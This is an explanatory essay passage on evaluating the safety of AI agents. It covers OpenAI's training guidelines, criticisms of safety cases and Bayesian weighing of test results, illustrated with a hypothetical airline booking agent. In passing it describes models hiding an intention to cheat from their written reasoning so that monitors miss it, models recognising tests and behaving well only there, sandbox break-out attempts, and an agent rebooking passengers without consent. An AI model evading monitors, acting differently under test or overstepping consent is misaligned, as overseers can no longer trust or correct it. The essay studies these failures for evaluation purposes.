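The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the guidelines' recommendations for developers. These are to review training data, have models from the current run try to break out of their sandbox (the closed environment that contains them), keep records that nobody can alter, and monitor agents live, with the power to pause a run. The evidence for these measures would differ in kind, since a sandbox test searches for a violation, while a test of the monitor would give a rate, the share of harmful actions it catches. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need a separate argument for deploying the model.

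OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the new processes OpenAI had introduced. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. At each stage, it asks whether its protections together are sufficient.

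One criticism of safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. The people who write them set out to show that a system is safe, so they may look mainly for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. Suppose an unsafe agent has a 20% chance of passing any one version of a test, and a safe agent has a 95% chance. A single pass is then fairly strong evidence of safety. But if the developer tries five independent versions and reports only the best result, the unsafe agent has a 67% chance of passing at least once. OpenAI's guidelines offer a partial remedy: recording dissent and holding pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. A developer can also require its staff to report every version of a test they run.

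Safety cases can also miss hazards. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for. The argument leaves out some risks if they draw it too small, and they have to answer for things they can't control if they draw it too large. The airline might draw its boundary around the agent and leave out the staff who take over difficult cases. Its argument could then be sound for the agent and still fail in a storm, when the agent hands over more passengers than the staff can serve.

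Long doubts that these engineering methods work for advanced AI without a better scientific understanding of how capable agents behave. thezvi also worries about the "enumeration pattern" in OpenAI's approach to residual risk, presumably because a list covers only the dangers somebody thought of. A list is still useful because it lets an outsider point out what is missing.

The third criticism is that a safety case may conclude that a system is "acceptably safe" without stating how confident anyone should be. Anthropic would ideally like a safety case to end with a bound on the probability of catastrophe. This is difficult because small doubts accumulate. If a conclusion needs 50 conditions to hold and each has a 99% chance, the chance that all 50 hold is about 61% if they are independent. If we assume nothing about how they depend on one another, it could be anywhere from 50% to 99%. A reader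 who finds each step convincing can easily overlook the accumulated doubt.

### The case for combining

The airline has to combine its evidence somehow, because it must choose A, B or neither. Managers who read the table and form an impression are still weighing the results against each other, but without stating the weights. Someone who favours a formal method can reasonably object that this is less honest than a calculation.

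Expected harm would be a real common unit for these results. If one in every 1,000 tool calls returned a false confirmation, A would leave an average of 0.9 unhandled per 1,000 calls and B 0.13, and the airline could attach a cost to each. But the conformance test showed only that A can rebook without consent, not how often it does, so the calculation lacks its most important figure.

Bayesian statistics offers a more general method, which doesn't need a common unit. It starts with the odds that a claim is true and updates them with each result:

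new odds = old odds × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false)

The airline might start with even odds that B looks up a booking before promising a seat in nearly all real conversations. B then passes a fault test with false confirmations. If the airline thinks an agent with this habit would pass 90% of the time and an agent without it 15%, the odds rise to 6 to 1. Next, B passes a conformance test of the rule that it must verify bookings. If the corresponding pass rates are 80% and 20%, the odds rise to 24 to 1, or a probability of 96%.

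This calculation can include an ablation result, although the average couldn't. An effect of 0.41 nats from ablating a head that copies references is about equally likely whether or not the agent looks up bookings, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The same effect might considerably change the odds of a claim about how the model copies references.

The multiplication is correct only if the two tests are independent once the truth of the claim is fixed. Suppose both use the same practice database, and its replies include a reminder to check the booking. An agent without the habit that passed the first test probably did so because it followed the reminder, so it may have a 70% chance of passing the second, instead of 20%. The second pass then multiplies the odds by 80/70, or about 1.1, instead of 4. The probability ends up at 87%. (The reminder isn't far-fetched.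 When He and colleagues removed a cue to re-read the reservation, agents accepted the false confirmation in every run.)

Ideally, the airline would estimate these probabilities from records of many earlier agents, including their test results and their behaviour in real use. Without such records it has to guess, and the result depends on the guesses. If an agent without the habit would pass the fault test 45% of the time, for example, the final probability falls from 87% to 70%. A Bayesian can count this as a strength, because the calculation exposes an assumption that would stay hidden in an informal judgement. That is a good reason to do the calculation with several sets of guesses. If B comes out ahead with all of them, the airline can worry less about which set is right. Otherwise, it can see which guesses change the result and measure those next.

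### Using one method to check another

The four methods can also be useful together even when nobody combines their results into a number. In 12 of A's 80 failed benchmark tasks, say, the agent tells the passenger that there are no seats although a later flight has some. The cause may be A's scaffold rather than the model, because the logs show that the search tool's replies were unusually long, and the scaffold passes only the first part of a long reply to the model.

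The engineer first shortens the replies in tasks that A normally solves, and A makes the same false statement. This shows that shortened replies can cause this kind of failure. She then delivers the full replies in the 12 failed tasks, and A solves 11. If A keeps failing those tasks when she reruns them unchanged, the shortened replies were very probably the cause. The airline should then fix the scaffold, because a better model would not see the later flights either.

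Two checks of the same work can disagree. Yu had a model repair a fault in some code, once with automatic feedback from the project's public tests and once without. The repair made with feedback passed both tests written for that fault. When Yu tested the whole code base, four other tests failed, so both attempts counted as failures under a rule fixed in advance. Those four failures looked like problems with the configuration or the computer, but Yu couldn't confirm this without knowing which tests already failed in that environment before the repair. Yu proposes recording this in future studies. Reporting only the tests for the fault would have hidden the four failures, and reporting only the overall result would have hidden that the repair passed the tests for the fault. Even with both results, a single pair of runs can't show whether the feedback caused the difference between the two attempts.

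Observing a system in real use can expose hazards that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures, changed the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The new evaluations can show whether the same problems return. They are weaker evidence about new problems, because OpenAI used the same failures to design both the evaluations and the fixes.

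### When agreement counts

Agreement between methods is strong evidence when they would probably fail for different reasons. If B handles false confirmations in a fault test, and staff who check a random sample of live conversations find no promises of missing seats, the results support each other well. The fault test might have used unrealistic faults, and the live sample might have contained no faults, but neither problem would cause the other.

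Two tests together provide much less evidence if they share a grader. El Filali and Bedar point out that when a language model judges an evaluation, its biases carry over into the results. If the airline uses the same model to judge both its benchmark and its conformance test, and that model gives polite replies higher scores, an agent that politely breaks the rules can do well on both.

Tests can also miss the same problem because they share a format. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how models behave as a conversation develops. Ten single-prompt tests could agree and all miss a model that gives in on the fifth request. A model that recognises tests poses a similar problem, because it may behave well in all four kinds. To find out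 whether it behaves differently outside tests, researchers would have to suppress the recognition or observe real use.

Safeguards can also share a weakness. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that one can limit the harm if another fails, but it notes that a model is harder to monitor if it leaves its intention to cheat out of its written reasoning. If a developer's alignment test and live monitor both depend on that reasoning, the same omission could cause both to fail.

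A tester can measure how often two checks miss the same violations by planting known ones. Suppose the airline adds 100 conversations in which an agent rebooks without consent, and each check misses 20 of them. If the misses were independent, both checks would miss about four of the same conversations. If they both miss 18, the second check has caught only two violations that the first one missed, and the airline would gain more from a different kind of check than from a third one like these.
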